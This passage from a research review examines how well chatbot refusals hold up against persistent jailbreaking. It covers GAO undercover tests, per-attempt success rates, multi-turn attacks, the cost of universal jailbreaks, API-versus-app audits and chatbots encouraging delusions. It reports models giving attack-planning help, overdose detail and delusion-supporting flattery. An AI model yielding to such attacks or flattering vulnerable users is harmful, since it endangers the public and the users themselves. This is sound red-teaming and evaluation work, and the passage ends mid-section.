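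Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer. For the persona and rewriting attacks, it became about as strong as for an ordinary harmful answer, but the model kept writing. This refines Qi and colleagues' explanation by showing that the signal can appear later in an answer, even though refusal is largely confined to the start.

If the link between recognition and refusal is the weak point, strengthening it should help. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the two signals rose together, before and during the answer. In Llama and Qwen, the average attack success rate fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its earlier level, and over-refusal did not increase. The training also included ordinary examples of refusing harmful requests, so the stronger link may not explain the whole drop.

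### Does refusal respond to harm or to wording?

All of this depends on the internal signals actually representing harm, and *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason for caution. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, because the probe still classified most of the harmless sentences as harmful. When the researchers reworded those sentences to no longer resemble the originals, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

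The probes had evidently learned the usual form of a harmful request. The model may still have a better representation of harm, since a probe may detect only the most obvious pattern. The role-play study is less prone to this problem because its harmful and harmless versions share the same form. But they use different words, so alarming vocabulary may account for some of the difference between them.

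In a forum analysis, one author goes further and argues that the refusal direction mainly tracks whether a text is a command or a statement. The author extracted a direction from stock phrases of refusal and agreement in nine models, then measured 20 sets of four short texts, each harmful or harmless and phrased as a command or a statement. The form of a text affected its score much more than its harmfulness did, and in most sets the harmless texts scored slightly higher than the harmful ones.

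The method doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The direction came from phrases like "I can't" and "Of course", not from requests that the models had refused or answered. It gave similar rankings in models without safety training, which hardly ever refuse, so it probably captures something other than the refusals that safety training produces. The analysis also didn't record whether the models refused any of the 80 texts, and a plain statement contains nothing to refuse. The statistical technique picks out how the pairs of phrases vary most, which need not be what they have in common. The analysis does show that a direction can carry a lot of information about sentence form, which is a good reason to control for sentence form.

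Evidence from actual refusals suggests that models don't refuse mainly because a request is phrased as a command. When Xie and colleagues turned the commands in SORRY-Bench into questions, no model became much more willing to help.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a test that varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately.

| Request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% |
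| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% |

Alarming words caused many false refusals, but 100% of the harmful requests were refused with or without them, so the test couldn't detect a smaller contribution from the words. It also varied vocabulary but not sentence form, so it answers only part of the forum argument. The result still helps interpret an experiment in which Golchin and Wetter removed incriminating language and moved some requests to new settings, after which their attacks worked far more often. If removing the words alone has little effect, the new settings may explain much of the increase, though this comparison combines two separate studies.

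Model families may also differ in what triggers refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 responded to harm but only weakly to broader moral content, whereas refusal in Llama responded to both. The causal test behind the OLMo result used only 42 pairs of requests.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations give different meanings to the same high score on a direct-request test.

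| Explanation | What a high score shows | What should happen inside a role |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording | It recognises harm in the tested wording | It answers, and also calls the request harmless if asked |
| Other instructions compete with refusal | It refuses when little competes with refusal | It answers, but calls the request harmful if asked |
| Safety training acts mainly on the first words | It refuses when it can open with a refusal | Signs of recognition return during the answer, which continues anyway |
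| Refusal depends on the form of the sentence | It refuses commands that resemble its training examples | Refusals change with sentence form, whatever the aim |

Competing instructions are the best-supported explanation for why role-play changes the answer, and the first-words explanation may describe why the model doesn't stop later. The model is more likely to miss the harm when someone rewrites or disguises the request. The evidence that sentence form is the main cause is weak. A direct-request test therefore misses more than a few unusual wordings, because even a perfect score doesn't show whether a model playing a role will refuse a request it recognises as harmful.

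A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would write eight versions of each scenario, with a harmful or harmless aim, as a command or a description, and with or without a role. Judges would record whether the model refused and whether its answer gave usable help. In a separate conversation, the researchers would show the model the whole prompt and ask whether answering it could cause harm.

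If the model fails to recognise harm, it should call the harmful prompts harmless in the same cases where it stops refusing them. If it recognises the harm but follows a competing instruction, it should still call them harmful while answering them. If refusal depends on the prompt's form, the model should refuse commands more often than other forms, whether the aim is harmful or harmless. The study in which models recognised scientific misconduct but still helped with it covers part of this test, but it didn't use role-play. Asking about harm may also prompt a model to notice harm it would otherwise have missed.

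Internal measurements on the same prompts would help to check for that, and researchers would need them to test the first-words explanation. They require access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence on recognition comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can run only the behavioural tests on closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, but the developers of those models could take the internal measurements.

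## What persistence obtains after a first refusal

A direct-request test ends when the model refuses, but a person who wants harmful help can keep trying. A 99% refusal rate offers little protection against determined people if they can get past a refusal in an afternoon, but if doing so takes months of expert work, the rate fairly describes what nearly every user will encounter. Researchers have measured this effort in hours, attempts, conversations and dollars.

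### Undercover with four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the test that comes closest to what a real wrongdoer would face. In spring 2026, its undercover investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, found that each of the four took less than 12 hours to produce feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack.

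GAO used two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the results A to D so readers can't tell which product gave which answers.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method more fully. GAO used an April 2026 survey and US web-traffic data to pick the four most used chatbots. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities designed to look like ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. They planned to end each test as soon as the chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

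The investigators began with prompts prepared from academic studies and from material by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the research organisation MITRE. According to Brinsa, these prompts failed on all four chatbots. A test that ended there would have rated all four as safe. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, using what GAO calls common ways of getting around safeguards. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by denying a request, removing information or suspending an account, but none stopped the investigators from getting what they wanted.

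GAO then checked whether the information would work. Most of the tests described so far left that judgment to a language model. By Brinsa's account, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. They also found and photographed suggested materials, looked into whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested locations. They built nothing, and for reasons of safety and time they did not verify every step. GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. This definition did not cover whether the attack would succeed, since that also depends on things like the weather and the police.

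### How far the GAO result reaches

GAO's tests are strong evidence that a refusal from a leading consumer product in spring 2026 did not mean the help was unavailable. But they are only weak evidence of how often persistence works, because four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate, over many repetitions, as low as about 47% (0.05^(1/4)). GAO also tested each chatbot on only one scenario, so a difference between two chatbots could come from the product or the task.

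The 12-hour figure may not apply to other users or topics. The invented identities determined what the companies could see about the user, but federal investigators did the typing, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A teenager might have taken longer or given up, and a practised jailbreaker might have needed only an hour.

GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That helps, because finding and sorting the material is much of the work. To measure how much it helps, someone would have to time similar people doing the same task with an ordinary search engine.

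Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, and Brinsa reports that every company said its products had changed since the tests. The products have certainly changed, as all four companies update their models often, but only repeating the tests could show that the same approach would now fail.

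### Three bad answers in 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied more specifically, telling GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three fell short of its current policy expectations. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, which would look good in a system card. But GAO concluded that what its investigators had obtained from the chatbot was viable for an attack.

Both can be right because they counted different things. Someone planning an attack may need only three bad answers, rather than 325, if those three contain the information that is hardest to find elsewhere.

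A person can also build a plan from answers that are each acceptable on their own, such as the campus map ChatGPT gave CCDH's researchers. A grader who sees one answer at a time can't notice this. OpenAI and GAO also applied different standards. OpenAI graded against its own policy, while GAO asked whether a person could act on the information. The count of three doesn't show which of these explanations matters most.

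The choice of unit alone can greatly change a result. Suppose a model gives three harmful answers across ten conversations of 30 answers each.

| What the tester counts | If the three answers are in different conversations | If they are in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 30% | 10% |

Counting conversations better reflects what a user gets, but a percentage of conversations means little unless the tester also reports how long they were. A conversation with 300 messages offers far more chances for a bad answer than one with three.

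### The arithmetic of trying again

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking competitions, measures effort by the chance that a single attempt works. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and uses attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Among the models added in November 2026 were Gemini 4 Neon, against which 5.7% of chemical attempts and 6.2% of biological attempts succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra, against which 1.4% and 2.9% did.

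These numbers look small until someone tries more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts don't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The chance that one attempt fails is (1 − *p*), and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If each attempt has a 5.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or 44%. At 1.4% per attempt, it is 13%. The table below adds a rate of 0.3%, the rate for GPT-6.1 Terra, which was the hardest model to break in a Gray Swan competition that ran from November 16 to 27.

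| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

If each attempt has a 5.7% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the twelfth attempt. At 1.4%, that takes fifty attempts. A safer model therefore delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how long people keep trying and whether anyone notices them. The 325 responses that OpenAI reviewed suggest that a determined user can easily make more than fifty attempts.

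### Why real attempts don't behave like dice

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. Real attempts break both assumptions, and the resulting errors are in opposite directions.

An average success rate of 5.7% could mean that every attempt has an independent 5.7% chance of working, which gives a 44% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It could also mean that 57 attacks in every 1,000 always work and the rest never do. In that case, someone who repeats one randomly chosen attack ten times still has only a 5.7% chance of success. For an attacker who only repeats the same attack, the true figure lies between 5.7% and 44%, depending on how often the repeats have the same outcome.

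Gray Swan's totals suggest that success is very uneven among red teamers. Across 4,508 red teamers and 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, where an attempt is one user message. Each person sent about 1,260 messages on average. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have broken a model at least once. Only 1,179 (26%) did, and they averaged 133 successes each.

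Much of the difference may come from how many messages each person sent rather than how skilled they were. Under the simple formula, a person who sent only 11 messages would have about a one in four chance of success, and in open competitions many people probably join, try a few things and leave. Without the number of messages each person sent, the totals can't separate the effects of skill and persistence.

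Attackers can improve their chances by learning from refusals, as GAO's investigators did when they read each refusal and adjusted their approach. If a hypothetical attacker's first attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point, the tenth attempt has a 10.4% chance. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is then 46%, compared with 13% if the chance stayed at 1.4%.

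Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak that works. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area FAR.AI tested. Someone who has an attack like that can make a hundred more requests with little need to find a new method for each. In the MLCommons test, the same model gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, which shows that an average over many attacks may reveal little about the one that works.

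### Conversations of several turns

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks. The models together also received 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the answers. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

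The last column of this table gives the number of independent single-message attacks needed to match the success rate of one multi-turn attack, calculated from Cisco's figures with the repeated-attempts formula.

| Model | Single message | Several turns | Equivalent single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
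| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | less than 1 |

For most of these models, a multi-turn attack was about as likely to succeed as five or six separate tries, so repetition alone could explain the higher success rate. GPT-5.4 is the exception among the models that did worse over several turns, and the conversation itself may well have weakened its refusals.

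Repetition can't explain the results for Amazon's three Nova models, which all did much better over several turns than on single messages. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, despite failing on a third of single messages. Conley and Chang concluded that single-message results don't reliably indicate how well a model resists attacks over a conversation. The reversal may be partly due to the tests, because the two sets of attacks don't seem to cover the same harms. The multi-turn categories include murder, where 61.33% of attacks succeeded, but also branded content, at 48.00%, which few people would consider dangerous.

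The Grok comparison is cleaner because Conley and Chang changed only whether the model reasoned before answering. The multi-turn success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A tester who doesn't record that setting could report either rate, and most readers would think both referred to the same model.

Cisco's figures are not comparable with refusal rates on plain requests, because even its single messages were attacks. The researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and tested the models without the filters a finished product would have. The attack success rates are therefore probably higher than ordinary users would see, though this matters less when comparing single messages with conversations.

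### What a reusable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measured effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. This is a stricter test than a single break, and failing it is more worrying because the attacker can reuse the attack.

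The team collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
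| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

A random search costs, on average, roughly the cost of one try divided by the share of combinations that work. For Grok 4.5, 63 in 1,000 combinations work, or about one in 16, so an average search cost of $58 implies somewhat under $4 per try. This is approximate because Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicate attacks.

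Expertise made a larger difference than the raw counts suggest, since the experts had half as many tries. Their success rate was 77% on Grok 4.5, against 6.3% for the random search, and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 1.8%. The experts mostly did better in the areas where random search had already done well. A cheap automated search therefore seems a good way to find where a model is weak, even if it badly understates how weak.

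Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is a lower limit, calculated from a search that found no working attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations work, the true share that work is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000 working attacks. The search also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues put off to a later version. GAO's investigators succeeded by adapting, and in the chemistry study an adaptive attack worked far better on GPT-5.2 than the fixed ones did.

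So "held" means only that a model withstood the attacks the team tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held. GAO's success with Claude and ChatGPT doesn't contradict the leaderboard either, because GAO tested earlier versions, adapted its prompts, and needed one workable plan per chatbot, not an attack that would work on most requests.

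FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The $58 doesn't cover the skilled labour needed to build such software. Someone who copies a working attack from a forum, however, pays almost nothing.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in other ways, the amounts changed but the order stayed the same. The previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood the attacks. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in one of five areas, where the number of expert-guided biological jailbreaks fell from ten to zero. In each of the other four, the number was similar or larger, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Differences this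 stable probably reflect how much each company has invested in safeguards.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defences that stop every known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The necessary defences include separate filters on requests, on the model's reasoning and on its answers, so that one can catch what another misses. Other developers already run these defences in their products, so it is hard for a company to argue that the standard is too demanding. A model may still be insecure even if it meets the standard, but failing it means the model has a weakness that its developer could have fixed.

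An attacker who doesn't care which model they use will choose the weakest, so the $14,000 for the strongest model matters less to the public than the $58 for another. The $14,000 matters much more if only the strongest models have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

### The same effort in different units

These studies support different statements about how far a refusal is from a harmful answer.

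| Study | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Under 12 hours on each of four chatbots | Information that GAO checked and judged viable |
| Gray Swan | 1.4% and 5.7% per chemical attempt for two recent models | One break of the safeguards |
| Conley and Chang | 7.89% to 88.30% of multi-turn attacks | The attacker's aim, as Cisco's labels define it |
| Timm and colleagues | $58, $278 and more than $14,000 | An attack that works on over 75% of requests in an area |

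These measures can't be converted into one another. Grok 4.5's 6.3% in the random search is the share of attacks that unlock most of an area, while Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on Gray Swan's chemical test is the share that work once. Time is perhaps the easiest unit to understand. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses the time its team needs to break each model, which the speaker acknowledges is a rough measure. The speaker thought that some safeguards had improved a lot but that all of them were still vulnerable, which is also a fair reading of the figures above.

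### What an account ban changes

All of this arithmetic lets the attacker continue for as long as they like. A company that watches for misuse can cut the attempts short. Suppose each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability *b*. The chance of success before the ban is then

$$S = \frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,b}$$

With *b* at 10%, a model that yields in 1.4% of attempts has a 12% chance of yielding before the attacker is banned, and a model that yields in 5.7% has a 38% chance. Without bans, both chances would eventually reach 100%. Monitoring helps most when the model is already hard to break, because the attacker needs many attempts and each one risks exposure.

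Bans are much less effective if the attacker can open new accounts. An attacker who uses five accounts, one after another, raises the chance of success from 12% to 49% against the stronger model and from 38% to 91% against the weaker one. Both chances would be higher still if the attacker learned from each ban. Companies can make new accounts harder to get by checking identity or payment details, but a person banned from one product can move to a competitor's.

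A ban must also come in time. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's undercover account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. By then GAO's investigators already had what they wanted. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A late ban can still help if it leads to a warning to the police, since carrying out an attack takes longer than planning one.

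For a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, there may be no account to ban, in which case *b* is zero. The developer also can't fix copies that people already have.

How much persistence adds to the total harm depends on how many people persist. Suppose 90% of ill-intended users give up after one attempt and 10% make 20 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of getting harmful help, and nobody is banned. About 3.7% of all these users would get harmful help, and two thirds of those would be people who persisted. If nobody persisted, the figure would be 1.4%. Only providers could estimate the real proportions, from their records of what people do after a refusal.

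## The same model through the API and the consumer app

Several safeguards in a consumer app, such as account bans, work outside the model. Researchers disagree about whether a safety test should cover the model alone or the whole product. There are good reasons to test the model alone, since every product built on it starts from the same trained behaviour and other teams can easily repeat the test. But a test of the product is closer to what the public gets.

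Most researchers test through the API because a program can send the requests automatically. Testing an app is much slower. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the providers. At that rate, the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench would take most of a working day. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tried to automate their app tests but could not get the program to work, so they entered every question by hand. Testing only through the API would be fine if the app gave the same results.

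### What can differ between the two routes

| Part of the system | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer asks for one by name | The provider chooses, and may switch during a conversation |
| System prompt | The developer writes one or leaves it out | The provider writes one, which users usually don't see |
| Safeguard classifiers | Few or none by default, depending on the provider | Often more, on both requests and answers |
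| Memory | None unless the developer adds it | Often on by default, and can carry over between conversations |
| Age checks | Left to the developer | The provider asks for or estimates the user's age |

Even the API doesn't give access to the model alone. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) notes that Google runs a child-safety classifier on Gemini's API, while OpenAI offers its moderation filter to developers as a separate, optional service. Anthropic's content filter, which blocked the openly dangerous requests in RefusalBench, also operated outside the app.

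Age checks mean that two people can type the same request into the same app and be treated differently, so a test from an account that looks like an adult's shows little about what a teenager would get. Steel and colleagues examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI and found that none of them verified a user's age at sign-up. In January 2026, OpenAI began using account activity to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it applies stricter settings if it predicts that the user is a minor or can't tell. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude's app but asks for proof of age only if it later sees signs that a user is a minor. None of the companies publishes error rates for these predictions.

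Memory is harder to study because it builds up over months of use, and testers usually start with a new account or switch memory off. A little evidence suggests that it could matter. In a pilot for *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 people and the chatbots they regularly used fill in the same personality questionnaires. The researchers found correlations between the people's answers and the chatbots', but did not test refusals.

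### The McGill audit

Steel and colleagues at McGill University ran the most direct comparison of the API and the app under attack. In May and June 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both, and Meta AI only through its app because it had no public API at the time. They took six categories of harm from a Canadian bill that would regulate chatbots: sexual images made without consent, bullying of children, encouraging children to harm themselves, hatred, violence and terrorism.

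The researchers set ten harmful goals within these categories and tried each three times in English and three in French. That gave 60 conversations for each of the seven systems, or 420 in total. An open-weight model played a determined user for up to 20 turns. Another model scored every answer on StrongREJECT's scale, and an attack counted as successful if any answer reached 0.75 out of 1. Of the 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded.

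| Product | Attack success, API | Attack success, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% (37 of 60) | 38% (23 of 60) |
| Gemini | 62% (37 of 60) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Claude | 2% (1 of 60) | 7% (4 of 60) |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% (3 of 60) |

Steel and colleagues report a rate of 10% in English and 3% in French for Claude's app. With 30 conversations in each language, that means three successes in English and one in French, or four in 60 overall. These four bring the total for the seven systems to exactly 145.

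Only ChatGPT shows a clear difference between the API and the app. If the conversations were independent, the true gap would probably be between 6 and 41 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the five-point gaps for Gemini and Claude, which both did slightly worse in the app. The audit doesn't show that either app is less safe than its API, but it makes it unlikely that Gemini's app is much safer.

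The differences between companies were much larger than most differences between the API and the app. Comparing Claude with Gemini leads to the same conclusion in either column, but ChatGPT and Gemini tied through the API and were 29 points apart in the app.

Repeated attempts produced both successes and failures in 27% of the combinations of goal, language and system, and in 50% of those for Gemini. A single refusal, through the API or the app, is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same goal again.

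### Why the ChatGPT gap has no clear cause

The fall from 62% to 38% may not be due to the safeguards in ChatGPT's app, because the two routes used different models. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API. The app gave their free account the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 the other 7%, sometimes switching between them mid-conversation. The researchers picked GPT-5.3-chat because its ability lies between those of the other two. That was reasonable, but the comparison is still uneven, since the app nearly always used the weaker model.

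A weaker model can lower the attack success rate without refusing more often. The judge scored how specific and convincing each answer was, so a small model that complied but gave a vague answer could score below 0.75. Smaller models may also lose more of their ability under attack, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Anthropic's tests of jailbroken models. Some of ChatGPT's apparent safety in the app could therefore be due to poor performance.

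The researchers saw no block in any of the 60 conversations in ChatGPT's app, but the app could still have added safeguards, since a system prompt or a filter that rewrites answers can work without leaving a visible sign. To tell whether the model or the app's safeguards explain the gap, someone would have to run the same attacks on GPT-5.3-mini outside the app. A success rate near 38% would point to the model, and one near 62% would point to the safeguards.

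The Gemini comparison has a milder version of this problem. The Gemini app used Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model tested through the API, 60% of the time and a lighter model the other 40%. Only the Claude comparison used the same named model, Haiku 4.5, through both routes.

Steel and colleagues also sent their API requests through OpenRouter, a broker that can pass a request to the company that made the model or to another host. They chose it because many outside developers reach the models this way, but part of any gap between the API and the app could come from the broker.

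The audit also didn't test direct requests. Every conversation involved a determined attacker, so we can't tell from its figures whether the app refuses plain requests more often than the API does, or how much a refusal rate from either one would overstate safety.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1, adding the consumer app's instructions made harmful answers to single messages about one-eleventh as common. In the McGill audit, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better in the app than through the API. App instructions may work well on plain requests and do little against a persistent attacker, but two tests of different models can't establish that.

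### A low attack score from a filter that blocks harmless messages

Meta AI had the lowest attack success rate of the four apps, at 5%. Its safeguard classifier blocked 87% of the conversations, usually at the opening message, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful. It sometimes also locked the account for 24 hours.

A block ended the conversation, so the 5% rate shows little about how Meta AI behaves once a user gets past the filter. If 52 of the 60 conversations ended in a block, only eight continued, and the attack succeeded in three of those. Eight is too few for a reliable rate, and the filter may have let some topics through more than others. Still, an attacker whose first message did not trigger the filter might have succeeded much more often than 5% of the time.

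Steel and colleagues did not test how often the products refused harmless requests. They defend this by arguing that competition largely corrects over-refusal because annoyed users leave, while nothing similar pushes companies towards safety. This is plausible in general, but competition had evidently not corrected Meta AI's filter by June 2026.

The total also mixes harms of very different seriousness. All four successful attempts in Claude's app involved help with finding tools to make sexual images of real people. ChatGPT gave this help in all six conversations through the API and all six through the app, so the app made no difference. The researchers considered this help less directly usable than some of the self-harm material. In two of six attempts at one self-harm goal, Gemini's app gave specific and dangerous detail about an overdose.

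Apps can also protect people in ways that a count of harmful answers doesn't measure, for example by giving the number of a crisis line. Across all seven systems, 49 of the 84 conversations about self-harm included a crisis line or similar resource. Claude's app offered one in 11 of 12 conversations and Gemini's in five of 12. But in three of the 49, the system also gave the harmful content. A judge who treated offering a crisis line as a refusal would have recorded those three conversations as safe.

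### Long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking in a long conversation, and compared the results from the API and the consumer app. A refusal test would miss this harm almost completely, because the user never asks for anything forbidden.

The researchers reported 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They used 14 opening messages that suggested, for example, mania or belief in a conspiracy, and tried each one on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app. The language model Kimi K2 played the user. In the app tests, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that earlier conversations could not influence later ones.

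Two assistants graded every answer. They marked each instance of four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, support for a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (disagreement, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help), and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average totals per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and route | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
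|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, while GPT-5 scored slightly worse in the app. The evidence for the GPT-4o difference is good, but the GPT-5 difference in negative behaviour is only 0.31, well within the uncertainty of the two scores. GPT-5's larger difference in positive behaviour is suggestive, but with 14 conversations per route it could be chance. The firmest conclusion is that GPT-5 did not show the advantage in the app that GPT-4o did.

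GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o through both the API and the app. Its negative score was less than a sixth of GPT-4o's through the API, but just under a third in the app. An API test alone would have overstated the improvement for people who use the app.

At the start of conversations, GPT-4o supported delusions and escalated much more through the API than in the app, but after about turn 15 the two were nearly the same on both behaviours. A test of only the first few messages would have overstated how well the app protected someone who kept talking for an hour.

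The graders often disagreed about individual answers. The correlation between graders' scores was 0.52 for positive and negative behaviour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and only 0.09 for harmful advice. But the main comparisons came out the same whichever assistant did the grading, and also when GPT-5 did it.

OpenAI's documentation said the API version of GPT-5 in this test pointed to the version then in use in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this but list several things that could still have differed, including the system prompt, filters and access to tools. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and the researchers saw no sign that the API did the same. Like the McGill team, they used OpenRouter, so the broker is another possible cause.

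### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in October 2025. Two months earlier, another project had tested the same two API models with the same 14 openings. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, but GPT-5 went from showing about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August to showing clearly more positive than negative in October.

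If a difference in the two projects' methods had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected GPT-4o as well, but GPT-4o's results were stable. It is more likely that OpenAI changed the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". Users could expect changes from that name, but readers of the August results could not tell from it that the results no longer applied.

Steel and colleagues saw a similar change in a more controlled test. Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during their audit, so they repeated all the API attacks on it with the same attacker and judge.

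| Attacks through Gemini's API | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 62% |
| Encouraging child self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| English | 57% | 77% |
| French | 60% | 47% |

The overall rate barely changed between versions, but the newer model was much harder to attack on self-harm and much easier to attack on bullying. The counts are small, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. Even so, it would not have been safe to assume that a gap measured between Gemini's API and app on the older version still held for the newer one.

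### A hundred direct statements by both routes

Lipphardt and colleagues came closer to a direct-request test than the McGill researchers, who used persistent attacks, or Kirgis and colleagues, who used long conversations. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 single messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the consumer app. The messages covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group that included violence and crime. Some openly asked for harmful help, while others expressed prejudice or asked ordinary questions about history and politics.

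For each message, three judges decided which of the two answers was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or filtered. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a pair of the researchers working together. The table shows for how many of the 100 messages each judge found one route stricter. For the rest, the judge saw no difference.

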